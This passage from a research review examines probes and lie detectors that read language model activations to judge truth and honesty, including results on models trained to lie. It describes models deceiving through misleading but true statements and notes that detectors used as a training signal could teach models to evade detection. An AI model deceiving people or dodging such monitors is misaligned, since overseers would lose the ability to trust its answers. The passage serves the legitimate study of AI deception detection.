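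The move to MedMCQA removed about three quarters of the lead. Rewriting its questions in the format of MedQA made no difference, so Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam writers came up with the wrong answers. That would be another shortcut, since a probe might learn what wrong answers in one exam have in common. For the two larger models, asking the model whether an answer was correct and reading the probability of "yes" worked about as well as the probe.

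Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered text more harshly, with changes such as typos, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. On simple facts, probes began with AUROCs of at least 0.96 and got steadily worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. They trained new probes on each altered version, so the drop can't come only from probes failing to transfer. The model itself separated true from false less clearly, which may be partly because garbled text is harder to understand.

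*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports the steepest fall. The AUROC of an "honesty direction" learned from the original wording of TruthfulQA questions dropped from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrased questions. Swapping a few words lowered AUROC about as much as translating a question into another language and back. If rewording were the whole cause, heavier rewording would probably have lowered it more. The paraphrased questions came from a held-out set, so the new questions may explain part of the fall.

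### How much of the objection remains

Researchers have offered different explanations for the negation failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found. Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the model, since probes on more capable models transferred better. Haller and colleagues think the problem lies in the probe, because a new one trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as before.

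Both findings could be true. A model might separate true from false along one direction in plain sentences and along another in negated ones. A probe trained on one kind of sentence would then work on that kind but fail on the other. The layer also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers and Poulis and colleagues found the reversal in early ones.

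The conceptual objection has only a partial answer. Garg's transfer tests make it unlikely that wording explains the best results. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on empirical facts also worked on fiction, where "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" counts as true. This rules out properties such as "accepted by scientists", but "commonly believed" and "what a typical text would say" are harder to rule out. A good test would be to train a probe on ordinary facts and try it on popular myths that the model can identify as false.

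Even an accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who predicts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions come entirely from the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, and he buys shares based on his own mistaken forecasts. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) therefore propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate, logically coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model to produce its output.

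Evidence is mixed on whether models use the truth directions that probes find. Jayabahu added the direction from the accurate probe to the activations of the Gemma model trained to lie, and at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. Ying and colleagues found that most narrow truth directions slightly increased a model's preference for correct answers, while the general direction reduced it. A probe can therefore detect a property accurately even if changing the activations along its direction has little effect on the model's answers.

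### Where the comparison with news classifiers fails

A classifier that learns only from wording can't tell a true report from a false one in a case like the council's library vote, because the text doesn't contain the facts that make a report true. A language model's activations depend on both the text and what the model learned in training. If that training covered the vote, a probe might tell the two reports apart. This is probably why probes trained on numbers also worked on translations when the wording classifier didn't. If the vote took place last Tuesday and isn't in the model's training data, the probe has much the same limitation as the news classifier.

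A probe for honesty also needs different labels from a probe for truth, since a model can repeat a myth honestly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) labels a reply a lie only if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer that it otherwise gets right, so a fact-checker could not assign the label from the reply alone.

Some deception probes take a cheaper route that closely resembles outlet labels. Researchers tell a model to be honest in some cases and deceptive in others, then label every reply by its instruction. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on contrasting instructions of this kind and reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception, as Jayabahu notes. But models don't always follow instructions. Let a be the share of replies that are lies under the honest instruction, and b the share under the deceptive one.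 With equal numbers of each, the label matches actual lying at a rate of

½ × [(1 − a) + b].

If the model never lies under the first instruction and lies 60% of the time under the second, one label in five is wrong. Jayabahu also inserted replies that didn't state the secret value and so couldn't be lies. Probes could still identify which instruction the model had received, much as RoBERTa could still identify outlets after Zhou and colleagues shuffled their ratings.

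*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. Cooney checked those beliefs in the models' written reasoning and confirmed that they carried over to new tasks. When models were only instructed to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. On the 13 trained models, the two activation probes and a detector based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a detector that read the written reasoning still performed well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison somewhat favours this detector, because Cooney selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. If developers use any such detector as a training signal, a model may learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest.

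Deception doesn't always involve a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some open models could reliably deceive with statements that were misleading but not false. A perfect truth probe would not flag these statements, just as a perfect fact-checker would not flag the Chicago Tribune's accurate story about the doctor who died after a vaccination.
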